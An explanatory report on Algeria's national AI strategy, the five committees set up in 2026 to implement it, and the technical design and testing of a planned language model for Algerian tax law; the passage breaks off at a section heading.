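# Algeria's five committees for carrying out its national AI strategy

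## Algeria's AI strategy and the bodies behind it

Algeria has set up five committees to carry out its national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, Whitehead reported in *Algeria Creates Five Committees to Implement AI Strategy* on 13 September 2026. After a meeting on 20 October, the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research listed their subjects in a statement that appears in L'Expression's *Enseignement supérieur*: data and infrastructure, financing, large language models, the AI doctorate, and international cooperation.

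The strategy is a plan for AI research, skills and use up to 2030, and it predates the committees by several years. Several ministries and an expert council are involved in it. In May 2026 the prime minister's office still called it a draft.

### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, the model computes the probability of each possible next word fragment in a passage. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After training on enough text, the model can answer a question or summarise a law by predicting one fragment after another.

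An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable machines can download, run and adapt it. Other developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. The machines need accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of accelerators, while running or adapting an existing one takes far fewer.

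Sovereign AI is AI that a state can run and change on its own territory without a foreign supplier's permission. Kamel Baddari, the higher education minister, has spoken of an economy that guarantees "sovereignty and mastery of technologies", according to ITWeb Africa's *Algeria launches public service AI*. An open-weight model on a server in Algiers largely meets this definition even if a foreign company trained it, because the company cannot switch it off from abroad. Chips are a weaker point because a supplier can refuse to sell more.

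The Algerian government seems to accept a mixed approach. Its 2025 submission to a United Nations commission, *Contribution by Algeria to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme*, lists further training of existing models on local data among the technical subjects where foreign partners could help. One of its examples is Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023 that was already old by 2025.

### From a 2019 workshop to a 2026 draft

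Accounts date the strategy's first version either to 2019, when drafting began, or to 2020, the first year in the plan's title. The higher education ministry called about 150 people from universities, research centres and business to Constantine on 1 and 2 December 2019, according to its concept note *Atelier de préparation du projet du Plan national de l'intelligence artificielle 2020-2030* (2019). They were to appoint working groups for a white paper on teaching, research, and the effects of AI on society and the economy. The ministry meant to present its strategy by early February 2020, but Abdelbaki Benziane, then the minister, launched it almost a year later, on 18 January 2021, according to Sawahel (2021), in *Strategy for research in artificial intelligence launched*.

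The concept note also includes a scale from a 2018 report by the Canadian research institute CIFAR. Countries in the top group have clear policies and a fixed budget. Those in the middle group have strategies that set goals without any commitment to carry them out, and those in the bottom group have only announced that they will write a strategy. Algeria was then in the bottom group. It has since moved up, but in October 2026 the financing committee was still presenting its first estimates of the public money needed for infrastructure, so Algeria did not yet have the fixed budget that defines the top group.

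The 2021 version was a strategy for research and innovation that started with the universities. Mokhtar Sellami, a research official who had worked at the ministry, told Sawahel that it would push graduate students towards applications in bioinformatics, computer vision and decision support, and provided for two new institutions for data and AI. Mahieddine Djoudi, an Algerian computer scientist at the University of Poitiers, was less hopeful. He expected the plan to be hindered by poor computers, the late arrival of digital technology in Algerian society and a "total absence" of AI culture, above all in the universities.

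A broader version of the strategy followed. In 2023 the government formed a National Scientific Council for Artificial Intelligence, the AI Council, to advise it. Middle East AI News' *AI stakeholders convene to advance Algeria's national strategy* dates the main revision to 2023, while iAfrica, a news site on African technology, dates it to 2024. The work may have spanned both years. The Government of Algeria credits the strategy to the AI Council and says it was unveiled in December 2024 at the African Startup Conference in Algiers. Ecofin Agency's *Algeria Unveils AI Strategy to Boost Digital Transformation* (2024), written three days after the event, gives the exact date, 7 December. The trade site AlgeriaTech News dates the same conference to 15 September 2024, which looks like a mistake.

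The AI Council also held a conference in Algiers on how to carry out the strategy between 2025 and 2030. The Middle East AI News report is undated, but it describes the African Union's June 2024 AI strategy as a current-year event and gives a total for African data investment "during 2024", which places the conference in late 2024, around the time of the unveiling.

Sources disagree on whether the strategy has been adopted. Another AlgeriaTech News article said that the AI Council "formally adopted" it on 8 December 2024. An advisory body can approve its own text, but the state evidently did not treat that as adoption. In November 2025 the Government of Algeria told the UN commission that the strategy was "currently in the process of adoption". On 25 May 2026 Prime Minister Sifi Ghrieb chaired a meeting to review what his office called the draft strategy. His office said action plans would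 follow once the Council of Ministers, the cabinet under the president, had adopted it. Algerian Radio's *Government Meeting* (2026) carries the full text. iAfrica described the same meeting as a review of progress on a strategy already "in active implementation", but the official wording does not support this.

The Council of Ministers met on 21 June and 12 July. Neither Algerian Radio's *Full Communiqué of the Council of Ministers Meeting* (2026) nor its *Council of Ministers Meeting Communique* (2026) mentions the AI strategy, although both discuss the state's new portal for digital services at some length. In early August the higher education ministry nevertheless began convening other ministries to carry out the strategy. The cabinet may have approved the text at another session, or the ministry may have decided not to wait for approval.

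### The six pillars

The 2024 version rests on six pillars. In the wording of Middle East AI News, with the content that other accounts supply, they are:

1. Advancing research and innovation. This pillar asks for more scientific work on AI and closer ties between laboratories and industry. AlgeriaTech News reported that the strategy also calls for a national target for AI publications, but in April 2026 it could find no public count to measure against one.
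2. Enhancing skills. Universities and training centres are to produce more specialists, starting from 74 master's programmes in AI at 52 universities.
3. Investing in infrastructure, chiefly data centres and the computing capacity inside them.
4. Promoting an AI ecosystem, which means investment and help for start-ups that sell AI products to businesses.
5. Establishing a regulatory framework. The Government of Algeria mentions privacy, citizens' rights and a controlled opening of state datasets. AlgeriaTech News adds rules for training data, for transfers across borders and for the transparency of algorithms, and found no public draft of any such law by April 2026.
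6. Focusing on priority sectors. Agriculture and health are on every list. Energy, industry and cybersecurity come and go.

The published lists of the strategy's pillars agree on research, skills, infrastructure and sectors but differ on the other two. When Merouane Debbah, who chairs the AI Council, presented the strategy in December 2024, he spoke to the state news agency of "creating a supportive environment" and of assisting start-ups, Ecofin Agency reported. One of the two AlgeriaTech News lists follows that version and has no separate pillar for regulation. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the "enabling environment" in the UN submission covers both digital infrastructure and the regulatory framework. A list without a regulation pillar may therefore include regulation under a broader one.

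Progress under the pillars is uneven, and outside judgements of it need some care. For instance, *IA : l'Algérie s'ouvre les portes du futur*, an August 2026 overview in L'Expression, describes national research projects from 2025 on soils and climate, and on detecting vegetable diseases from pictures of leaves, although AlgeriaTech News saw no visible AI programme in agriculture. The projects are still some way from a service that farmers could use.

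By May 2026 the prime minister's office was describing the strategy in terms of three "axes" (data, digital infrastructure and human skills) instead of six pillars. The committees fit the axes better than the pillars. One committee covers data and infrastructure, another covers doctoral training, and none has regulation in its title.

### The 7% target

Press reports on Algerian AI often repeat the target that AI should contribute 7% of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2027. Sid Ali Zerrouki, the minister of post and telecommunications, announced the target on 17 February 2025 at the CTO Forum, an industry event, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Algeria Targets 7% GDP from AI by 2027*. His ministry is not one of the two that supervise the AI Council.

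It is unclear what the 7% refers to. Telecom Review Africa's *Algeria bets on artificial intelligence to boost its economy* presents it as the ambition of the minister's "sector", to be reached through AI. AlgeriaTech News has described it once as the share of AI and once as the share of the whole information and communications technology sector. The second reading is more believable and fits better with the government's wider digital plan, which aims for the digital sector to reach 20% of GDP (Njoya, 2025, *Algeria Aims for Full Digital Transformation by 2030 with New Strategy*).

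None of these reports explained how to measure the contribution either. AlgeriaTech News linked the 7% to a forecast that Algeria's AI market would grow from $498.9 million in 2025 to $1.69 billion in 2030, about 27.7% a year. That market is far too small to make up 7% of GDP. At that rate it would be worth some $0.8 billion in 2027, while Algeria's economy produces more than $250 billion a year, 7% of which is upwards of $17 billion, over twenty times as much. Market size is also the wrong measure, since GDP counts the value that producers add, not their total sales. Including the extra output that AI brings to farming or oil and gas would require an estimate of what those industries would have produced without it, and nobody has published one.

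Officials appear to have stopped using the figure. It is absent from the submission of November 2025, the prime minister's statement of May 2026 and the higher education ministry's statement of October. *National AI Program Positions Algeria for Digital Growth*, published by We Are Tech Africa in 2026, still attributes a target of "up to nearly 7%" to the authorities. The figure is of little use for judging the strategy because 2027 is weeks away and there is no method for measuring it.

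### Who does what

The Ministry of Higher Education wrote the first strategy and has the leading role in carrying out the current one. It oversees the universities and much of the country's public research. Baddari also chairs the multisectoral meeting, a recurring gathering of ministries and national bodies. The five committees report to this meeting.

The Ministry of Knowledge Economy, Start-ups and Micro-enterprises, under Noureddine Ouadah, handles the commercial side. Its main tool is a "start-up label", which gives young companies access to direct contracts with national companies. In mid-2026, AlgeriaTech News counted about 2,300 label holders among more than 7,800 registered start-ups. The ministry also runs an online platform that matches established firms with start-ups and laboratories, and large companies that join these projects can claim tax exemptions. An adviser at the ministry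 signed the UN submission, which may be one reason so much of it is about start-ups.

Meriem Benmouloud heads the High Commission for Digitalisation with the rank of minister. The commission's own National Digital Transformation Strategy, which Benmouloud presented in May 2025, also runs to 2030. Its best-known product is Dzair Digital Services, a portal designed to open with 52 public services, from civil registry documents to land records, and a built-in digital identity system. AI is only part of the commission's work, but a government AI system will need the records and connections it is putting in place.

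The AI Council has the least formal power of these bodies. The higher education and knowledge economy ministries jointly founded and supervise it. Its members come from Algeria and the diaspora. Its chair, Debbah, also directs a research institute at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. According to Middle East AI News, the council advises the government on AI policy and on strategy across sectors. AlgeriaTech News describes it as overseeing the strategy, but neither account mentions a budget or any authority to instruct a ministry.

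The remits of these bodies overlap in several places, though the division is reasonable on paper, with one ministry for knowledge, one for companies, a commission for the state's own systems and a council for advice. The overlap is clearest in language models, which one of the committees under Baddari's meeting exists to build. Ouadah has said that the knowledge economy ministry is also working to develop AI models, Algerian Radio reported. Responsibility for skills overlaps too. Algerian Radio's *Launch of the National Training Program in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* describes a programme that the knowledge economy and vocational training ministries started in April 2026. It is separate from anything the universities do.

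Benmouloud represented Algeria in Shanghai in July 2026 and promised that it would be an active partner in the World Artificial Intelligence Organization, according to allAfrica's *Algérie* (2026). Two months later, Baddari's side had a committee for international cooperation, which works with the foreign ministry. The August roadmap also includes securing the storage of public-sector data in national data centres (Dzair Tube, 2026), a task close to the High Commission's own remit.

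Overlap need not be harmful. In April 2026, three ministries jointly set up a cluster for AI and cybersecurity start-ups at Sidi Abdellah, outside Algiers. But weak coordination is an old complaint in Algerian AI. Sari Mohamed (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Algeria*, found that poor links between universities, research institutions and industry slow progress and make state initiatives less effective. Those links cross ministries, since the universities answer to Baddari and the start-up programmes to Ouadah. L'Expression, in its August overview, described the new interministerial body's job as making the whole more coherent. Baddari leads that effort and also runs one of the ministries it has to coordinate.

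## How the committees were set up and how they report

The current phase began on 5 August 2026, when Baddari brought together representatives of several ministries and national bodies for a first coordination meeting. They agreed on aims and a joint roadmap. They also formed a joint committee to monitor the roadmap's stages against a set timetable, according to Elbilad's *وزير التعليم العالي يترأس أعمال الاجتماع التنسيقي الأول المخصص لتنفيذ الخطة الاستراتجية*, an Arabic report from the same day.

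The meeting seems to have been short, since El Khabar's *خطة عمل مشتركة لتجسيد الإستراتيجية الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, timestamped 11:26 that morning, already describes how it ended. The participants probably approved a text that the higher education ministry had drafted beforehand. This is normal for a first meeting, but it means the other ministries agreed to a list of aims before anyone had worked out what each would have to contribute.

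### From the first meeting to the fifth

The five committees seem to have been set up between 5 August and 13 September. The accounts of 5 August mention only the joint monitoring committee, and Whitehead reported on 13 September that the five had followed the first coordination meeting. No founding statement from the ministry or from Algérie Presse Service (APS), the state news agency, has come to light, so the exact date and the form of the decision are unknown.

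The five committees of September are probably the same five that the ministry listed in October. The number matches, and the October list includes large language models, the one subject that Whitehead singled out. The other four subjects are unconfirmed for September. A reshuffle within five weeks would be odd, but the ministry could have renamed or regrouped a committee without announcing it.

Baddari chaired the fifth multisectoral meeting on Tuesday 20 October, and each committee presented its progress. If the August meeting was the first, the ministry held five in 76 days, or one about every 19 days. The count is a little uncertain because the ministry called the August meeting a "coordination meeting" and the October one a "multisectoral meeting", and the dates of the second, third and fourth meetings are not known. The October meeting is the latest known, but at the same pace there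 would have been two more by early December.

On Monday 19 October, El Khabar's *الجزائر تسطر برنامجا للذكاء الاصطناعي يمتد إلى غاية 2030* described an AI programme running to 2030 that came out of a meeting Baddari chaired. Two days later, Le Courrier d'Algérie's *Baddari réunit les entreprises économiques autour de l’IA* reported that he had gathered companies to prepare an "executive roadmap" to 2030. Both articles may describe the same meeting, in which case it took place by 19 October, before the fifth multisectoral meeting.

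The two newspapers differ on how far the work had got. El Khabar reported that the programme already existed, while Le Courrier d'Algérie reported that the roadmap was still being prepared. The second account fits better with the ministry's statement of 20 October that the financing committee was still working with representatives of unnamed companies on a proposal for a joint fund.

### The August roadmap and who took up each part

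The ministry did not assign the roadmap's six items to committees in its October statement, so the pairings below are based on the committees' titles and what each one reported.

| August roadmap item | Detail | Who had taken it up by October |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign open-source AI models for government | Wider use of AI in public services | Large language models committee, starting with tax law |
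| High-performance computing | Computing centres where research centres and start-ups can train models inside Algeria | Data and infrastructure committee (the purchases) and financing committee (the cost) |
| National data storage | Secure national data centres to process and store administrative and public data | Data and infrastructure committee |
| Skills | Intensive courses in data analysis and generative AI, with universities and research institutions | AI doctorate committee, for PhD students only |
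| A research centre and specialised research units | Moving academic work into industry | No committee |
| Safeguards | Ethical and trustworthy use of the technology | No committee |

The item on models has moved furthest since August. MEA Tech Watch's *Algeria advances national AI strategy with inter-ministerial implementation roadmap* (2026) noted a week after the first meeting that there was no date for the models and no word on which public services would use them first. By October the large language models committee had chosen a first subject, Algerian tax law, and given itself four months. It is less clear whether the promise of open source still holds. Software is open source when its developer publishes the code under a licence that lets others use and change it. The ministry used the term in August but not when it described the tax model in October.

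The committees cover skills much more narrowly than the roadmap did. In August the ministry spoke of short, intensive courses in data analysis and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), which could reach civil servants and engineers who already have jobs. The committee on the AI doctorate deals with people who will spend several years on a thesis. Other bodies may be running the short courses, since the knowledge economy and vocational training ministries have had their own programme since April, but none of the five committees reported on such courses in October.

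English-language accounts make the research centre sound more definite than Arabic ones do. Saada (2026), in *Kamel Baddari Launches Implementation of Algeria’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, calls it a National Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, while Elbilad and El Khabar call it "a scientific research centre". The ministry did not mention it in October. The closest item on the October agenda was a set of plans for a national research programme, presented by the thematic research network on AI, a grouping of researchers that is separate from the committees. The programme would fund projects but would not by itself create an institution. According to L'Expression, the network had earlier produced a white paper that recommended more specialised training, among other things.

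ITWeb Africa listed "stronger safeguards for public-sector applications" among the roadmap's priorities, but the Arabic accounts contain only an emphasis on ethical and trustworthy use, at the end of the item on data centres. No committee took this up, which is not surprising given that no rule, test or responsible body was attached to it.

Two of the committees, those for international cooperation and financing, have no clear counterpart in the roadmap. The August accounts contain little on international cooperation beyond a reference to learning from leading foreign examples. Financing is the more important addition, because the roadmap called for expensive computing centres, data centres and a research centre without an amount or a source of money for any of them. The financing committee was evidently added between August and September to address this gap.

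### What became of the joint monitoring committee

The main institutional result in August was the joint monitoring committee. L'Expression wrote that its creation marked the move from guidelines to action ("des orientations à l'action"). The ministry's account of the fifth meeting, in October, does not mention the committee.

The multisectoral meeting is most likely the monitoring committee under another name, since both bring the ministries together to follow how the strategy is being carried out. French-language reports add to the confusion by using "commission" for both the interministerial monitoring body and the five thematic committees. The monitoring committee may instead still exist separately and work without making public statements.

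The value of the monitoring depends on whether the two bodies are the same. If they are, Baddari chairs the group that checks progress on work his own ministry leads, and the committees report to the person with the most to gain from good news. A separate monitoring committee with members from other ministries could be more critical, at least in principle, but only if somebody outside it could read its findings.

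### What is public about the committees

Little is public about the five committees' legal basis, members, leaders, budgets, deadlines or publication requirements. Outsiders need this information to judge the committees.

A committee's legal basis determines what it can ask of others and who has to answer. In Algeria, this could be an executive decree, which the prime minister signs, or an order from one or more ministers. The ministry did not cite either a decree or an order in August or October. The cabinet may also not yet have formally approved the strategy. The ministry does use decrees for other parts of the work. For example, the research network's national programme is to have an executive decree, and the network brought an outline of the draft to the October meeting.

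Other new bodies have received a much clearer status. On 21 June the Council of Ministers approved a Supreme Council for the National Scientific Community Abroad, which the communiqué on Algerian Radio describes as an advisory body under the Presidency with administrative and financial independence. At the same session, ministers gave a new antiquities authority the legal form of a public industrial and commercial institution and a dedicated police force. Those are permanent institutions; for a working committee, a one-page order listing its members would be enough.

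The ministry has not named any committee members in its statements, although the October one gives some idea of who takes part. Representatives of the General Directorate of Taxes work with the large language models committee. Company representatives are in contact with the financing committee, and the foreign ministry's services are in contact with the international cooperation committee. The ministry does not name the AI Council or the High Commission for Digitalisation in either the August or the October statement. Both may well have been among the "national bodies" at the August meeting, since it would be strange to leave them out, but their role in the committees is unclear.

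Baddari chairs the multisectoral meeting, but the ministry did not say in October who leads each committee, so it is hard to know whom to ask when one falls behind.

The ministry announced no budget for the committees themselves, only the financing committee's first estimates for infrastructure. It said the equipment for the tax-law model is already available, but not which institution paid for it or lent it.

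None of the accounts of the August meeting includes the timetable itself. ITWeb Africa calls it strict, but the Arabic word in Elbilad and El Khabar, *muhaddad*, means only "specified". The October plan to write an executive roadmap to 2030 suggests that the August timetable was not very detailed. The October statement gives a fixed period for only one committee product, the tax-law model. That period is four months, which ends about 20 February 2027 if counted from the meeting. The committee on the doctorate promised a competitive entrance exam "soon", and the others gave no date.

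The committees also have no known duty to publish. El Khabar took the August statement from Baddari's official Facebook account. Posts there reach many Algerians quickly but are a poor archive, because the owner can edit or delete them and a new minister would presumably use a different account. In October the ministry issued a statement that newspapers could reprint, with a sentence or two on each committee. Readers therefore have only the ministry's summary of what the committees told the minister, and no minutes or committee papers to compare it with.

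### Working across ministries without the power to give orders

There is a good case for committees that cut across ministries, because most items on the roadmap need something that the higher education ministry does not control. For example, the researchers who can build the tax-law model are mostly in universities, while the people who know how tax officials apply the law work for the tax administration. Without a committee, Baddari's ministry would have to negotiate separately with every administration whose texts or records it wanted. A committee could also help ministries share computing. If several ministries each bought accelerators for their own projects, many of the chips would sit idle much of the time, and a shared centre would need fewer.

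Organising committees by subject also avoids a weakness of planning only by sector, in which the health and energy ministries each write their own AI plan and separately solve the same storage and staffing problems. The October plan for doctoral schools in six sectors, including health and public administration, at least starts from one common design.

Baddari can invite other ministries' representatives to meetings he chairs and make requests of them, but as a fellow minister he cannot instruct another ministry to hand over a dataset or pay for a machine. The officials who attend presumably still answer to their own ministers and put those ministers' priorities first. A ministry can also avoid cooperating without openly refusing, by sending a junior official or spending six months considering a request.

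The president can dismiss ministers who miss his deadlines, while the multisectoral meeting has no comparable power over ministers who ignore its requests. At the Council of Ministers on 12 July, President Abdelmadjid Tebboune gave the government at most one month to connect the digital systems of all sectors with each other, Algerian Radio reported. Three weeks earlier he had ordered the High Commissioner for Digitalisation to prepare a "national social map" before the return from the summer break. Presidential deadlines can still slip, but a minister who misses one has to explain the delay to the president.

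The July order could help the data and infrastructure committee, because the links built for citizens' services could also carry records to an AI system. But the order does not settle whether the committee may use those records. When an administration agrees to share a citizen's file so that another office can process an application, that agreement does not cover training a model on the file, and someone will still have to negotiate or impose that permission.

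Rival projects are harder to deal with. The AI models that Ouadah's ministry is developing are to be "tailored to the country's specificities", according to APS's *Toward developing AI models tailored to Algeria’s specificities* (2026), much like those of the large language models committee. The two efforts might complement each other, with start-ups building products on a state model. If they do not, those at Baddari's meeting can try to persuade Ouadah but cannot choose between the projects, so the prime minister or the president would have to decide.

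Expert advice does not fill this gap. The High Commission already has an advisory panel, a scientific and technical committee that Benmouloud launched on 23 October 2025 (We Are Tech Africa, *Algeria Appoints Expert Panel to Accelerate Digital Overhaul*, 2025). With the AI Council, that makes two groups of specialists advising the government. The five committees go beyond advice by dividing up tasks, estimating costs and planning purchases, which is the work that stalls when another ministry does not cooperate.

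The October reports partly fit this picture. The doctorate committee, whose work lies almost entirely within Baddari's ministry, gave a number of places and named the cities of the schools involved. The committees on data, financing and international cooperation, which depend more on others, reported outlines, first estimates and continuing talks. But one round of reports is weak evidence, and buying national infrastructure takes longer than organising an entrance exam however the work is arranged. The tax-law model is also some evidence against this picture, since the tax administration joined in and the work got a deadline, though that administration has an obvious use for the result. A harder test will be whether the committees can get the help they need from a ministry that gains little by giving it.

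## Building a language model for Algerian tax law

The large language models committee has the most concrete job of the five, which is to build a model for Algerian tax legislation. By the October meeting, it had divided the tasks with the General Directorate of Taxes and its other partners. The higher education ministry expects the model within four months, by about 20 February 2027.

The ministry has not said which model the committee is starting from, or whether it is starting from an existing one at all. The only public hint is the August roadmap, which Whitehead (2026), in *Algeria Approves Inter-Ministerial AI Roadmap Built on Sovereign Open-Source Models*, described as built around open-source models under national control. Musa (2026), in *Algérie : une IA dédiée à la législation fiscale d’ici février 2027*, pointed out that the authorities had also not said whether the tool would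 be open to the public or only to tax officials. No test or pass mark is public. The committee could therefore meet its deadline with anything from a demonstration on one laptop to a working service in every tax office.

Tax law is a sensible first subject. Finance laws, regulations and administrative instructions keep changing it, and a small business may have to read several documents to find one rule, as Musa notes. The texts are mostly public, and a single administration employs the people who know them best. Many questions also have one correct answer, such as a rate or a deadline, so testers can find mistakes more easily than they could in a model that gave farming advice. But a taxpayer who acts on a wrong rate may lose money.

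### Collecting and dating the texts

The committee first needs the tax codes, the yearly finance laws that amend them, the decrees that apply them and the tax directorate's instructions. Algeria's official gazette appears in Arabic with a French translation, so the committee has to collect and match two versions of each law. Older issues are scans that software has to convert to text, and one misread digit can change a 19% rate to 10%.

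Finance laws are hard to use directly because much of their content changes other laws. An article in a finance law may replace a single sentence of a code. Somebody has to apply each change and keep every version of the amended article, with the date it took effect, the date it ended and the law that changed it. The system can then select the version in force on the date the question concerns. Old versions still matter because a taxpayer in a dispute over 2023 needs that year's rules.

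An article number alone does not identify a rule. Article 93 of the 2026 finance law created a voluntary tax settlement. Article 93 of the Code of Tax Procedures lets taxpayers in financial difficulty ask for a reduction, according to Fassi (2026) in *تسوية جبائية جديدة في 2027.. ضريبة موحدة بـ 12% لهذه الفئة*. Both concern relief for people who owe tax, so a search could easily return the wrong one.

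The collection also has to include texts below the level of a law, because a model given only the codes would probably miss two developments from July 2026. A ministerial decree extended the voluntary settlement to more people, as Bahlouli (2026) reported in *Expanding the list of beneficiaries of the exceptional procedure*. The finance ministry also clarified that value added tax on a bailiff's invoice depends on the bailiff's own tax regime, according to Kimouche (2026) in *Finance Ministry Clarifies VAT Rules for Bailiffs’ Fees*.

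The rules have also changed since the committee's four months began. *تسهيلات جديدة لهؤلاء في تأجيل دفع الضرائب المتنازع عليها!* (Kimouche, 2026) reported on 18 November that the tax directorate would let large companies offer guarantees instead of paying 20% of a disputed tax while their case continues.

Newspaper summaries cannot replace the original texts. The 2026 finance law cancels tax debts from 2011 and earlier, and Fassi mentions no exceptions. The tax directorate's notice excludes debts linked to fraud for which a court has issued a final conviction, according to Ennahar's *بيان هام من المديرية العامة للضرائب* (2026). A model trained on Fassi's article would wrongly treat those debts as cancelled.

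Morocco's figures show roughly how large this job is for a whole legal system. Its government is processing the official gazette from 1913 to 2026, about 400,000 pages, and organising some 90,000 legal texts with 330,000 links between them, according to Alyaoum24's *وزير الذكاء الاصطناعي يعلن إطلاق نموذج لغوي مغربي مفتوح المصدر خلال سنة 2027* (2026). Tax law is a small part of Algeria's law, so four months may be enough to build a usable collection, particularly if the directorate already keeps up-to-date versions of the codes.

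### Three ways of building the model

The committee could train a new model from scratch, fine-tune an existing one, or use an existing one unchanged with retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of texts. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, so that it can base its answer on them. Fine-tuning and retrieval work well together.

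Their costs differ enormously. A common rule of thumb for training is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed per parameter for each token. About two of these (one multiplication and one addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

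The committee has published nothing about the size of its model, so the following figures are illustrative. They are calculated by assuming 8 billion parameters and accelerators that each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

- Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens takes 6 × (8×10⁹) × (5×10⁷) = 2.4×10¹⁸ operations. One accelerator would need 6,000 seconds, or an hour and 40 minutes.
- Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8×10⁹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 7.2×10²³ operations. One accelerator would need 1.8 billion seconds, or about 57 years. Finishing in four months would take some 170 accelerators running without a break.

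At about 500 tokens a page, 50 million tokens is 100,000 pages, which is probably more than all of Algerian tax law. The fine-tuning estimate therefore probably assumes too much text, but it covers only one pass through that text, and teams usually make many trial runs. Trial runs would also add to the computing needed to train a model from scratch, and a failed run could waste weeks.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Updating all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, which is more than many accelerators have. Low-rank adaptation, a popular alternative, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, for example, it can train two tables of 4,096 by 16 and add their product to the original. It then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million,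 or less than 1% as many.

Training from scratch takes much less compute for a very small model. *SozKZ* (2026), a project on Kazakh, trained models with 50 million to 600 million parameters. By the same rule of thumb, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens would need only about 25 hours on one accelerator. But models of that size are usually poor at applying rules with conditions and exceptions, which are common in tax law.

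Training data is another obstacle. Nobody has trillions of tokens of Algerian law, or of Algerian writing of any kind, so a new model would have to learn most of its Arabic and French from the same sort of web pages that existing models were trained on. The committee would use most of its computing power to recreate what it could get by downloading an existing model.

| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
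|---|---|---|---|
| What the team builds | A complete new set of weights | Changes to an existing model's weights | A searchable collection of texts |
| Training time in the illustration | 57 accelerator-years | Under two hours on one accelerator | None for the main model |
| What it is good for | Control over all the training data | Legal terms, the form of answers, local language | Current rates, dates and references |
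| What happens when a rule changes | More training | More training, and the old rule may persist | Someone adds the new text and dates the old one |
| Main weakness | Cost and lack of data | Unreliable memory for exact figures | Wrong answers when the search finds the wrong text |

Fine-tuning alone is a poor way to teach a model tax rates. Training spreads what the model learns across billions of weights. If a rate changes from 8% to 12%, no one can open the weights and replace the old figure, and a model trained on both rates may produce either. With retrieval, the system takes the rate from a document that an official can read and correct.

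The most plausible design for a four-month project is therefore an open-weight model with retrieval and some fine-tuning on legal vocabulary and how to answer questions. If the committee delivers on time, it will almost certainly have done so by adapting an existing model.

### Choosing a base model and connecting it to the law

The base model has to read legal Arabic and legal French, run on the committee's machines, and have a licence that allows government use. One candidate is Jais 2, a family of open models centred on Arabic (*Jais 2*, 2026). A general multilingual model might still do better, because the Algerian system also needs good French. It would be sensible to test several models on a few hundred Algerian tax questions before choosing one, because general rankings contain few such questions, if any.

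For fine-tuning, tax officials could write examples that pair a question and the relevant articles with a correct answer. Some examples should contain articles that do not settle the question, with an answer that says so. Otherwise the model learns to answer every question confidently.

For retrieval, software first cuts the laws into passages, usually one article each, and labels them with their law, language and dates. When someone asks a question, the system excludes passages that were not in force on the relevant date and searches the rest. It gives the best few to the model, which writes an answer and cites them.

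A language model for tax law probably needs both main kinds of search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words, so it is good at finding exact references such as "Article 122". Semantic search turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match a shopkeeper's everyday wording to a statute that uses none of the same words.

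### How the answers can go wrong

Retrieval reduces mistakes but does not remove them. The search can miss the right article, or the model can misread it. Testers can look for these signs:

| Failure | Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The answer relies on a repealed or expired article | The rate or deadline matches an earlier finance law | The collection has no end date for the article, or the model answered from memory |
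| The reference is invented | The cited law has no such article | The model wrote a plausible number without a passage to support it |
| The reference is real but does not support the answer | The article deals with another subject | The search confused two laws, or the model missed an exception |
| The Arabic and French answers disagree | The same question produces two rates or two sets of conditions | One version is missing, out of date or badly matched |
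| The answer accepts a mistake in the question | The user's wrong rate reappears as a fact | The model had too few examples of correcting a user |

Checking that a cited article exists would catch only invented references. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which a source must support the claim for the right place and date and have the right legal status. By that standard, a correct quotation from a bill is still an error if the model presents the bill as law.

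Disagreements between the model's Arabic and French answers are worth tracking, even though the Arabic text of the law is the original, because a tester can spot a problem without knowing which answer is right. This makes the test easy to run on thousands of questions.

Mistakes in the question matter most if the public uses the system, because a tax inspector is more likely to notice them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people who represent themselves in American courts, warns that a model will probably accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build on it.

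### A sample test question

The voluntary settlement makes a good test because the rule is about to change:

*A person who lives in Algeria has never registered with the tax office and wants to declare undeclared money voluntarily. What rate applies, under which article, and until when?*

In December 2026, the answer is a single tax of 8% under Article 93 of the 2026 finance law, with a deadline of 31 December 2026, if the person meets the article's conditions. The rate and deadline come from the tax directorate's notice in Ennahar. A very good answer would also mention the new settlement in the 2027 finance bill.

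Fassi reported on 6 December that the bill's Article 151 would set a 12% rate for residents unknown to the tax administration and keep the special settlement open until 31 December 2027. If parliament passes the article unchanged, the right answer on 20 February 2027 is 12%. If parliament drops it, the right answer is that the special settlement has ended. The article might be numbered differently in the final law, so the system should cite the published law rather than the bill.

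This is an unusually hard time to finish a tax model because the new finance law should take effect in January, about seven weeks before delivery. A model that the committee fine-tuned in November on the 2026 law, without retrieval, might well still give the rate as 8% in February and cite a real article number, even if the new law had changed the rate.

Testers can vary the same question to create more tests. They can ask it in French with the term *régularisation fiscale volontaire*, which the state news agency used in an August report on allAfrica, and in Arabic with *التسوية الجبائية الطوعية*, then compare the answers. They can also ask it in Algerian Arabic or include a false premise, such as that the 8% rate lasts until the end of 2027. In February 2027, they can ask about a declaration made in December 2026, for which 8% would still be correct.

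One question is too few to judge a system. If a system gets 10% of 300 questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. With 30 questions it is almost 11 points, which makes it hard to tell a good system from a mediocre one. Tax officials should write the questions, and the people training the model should not see them beforehand.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

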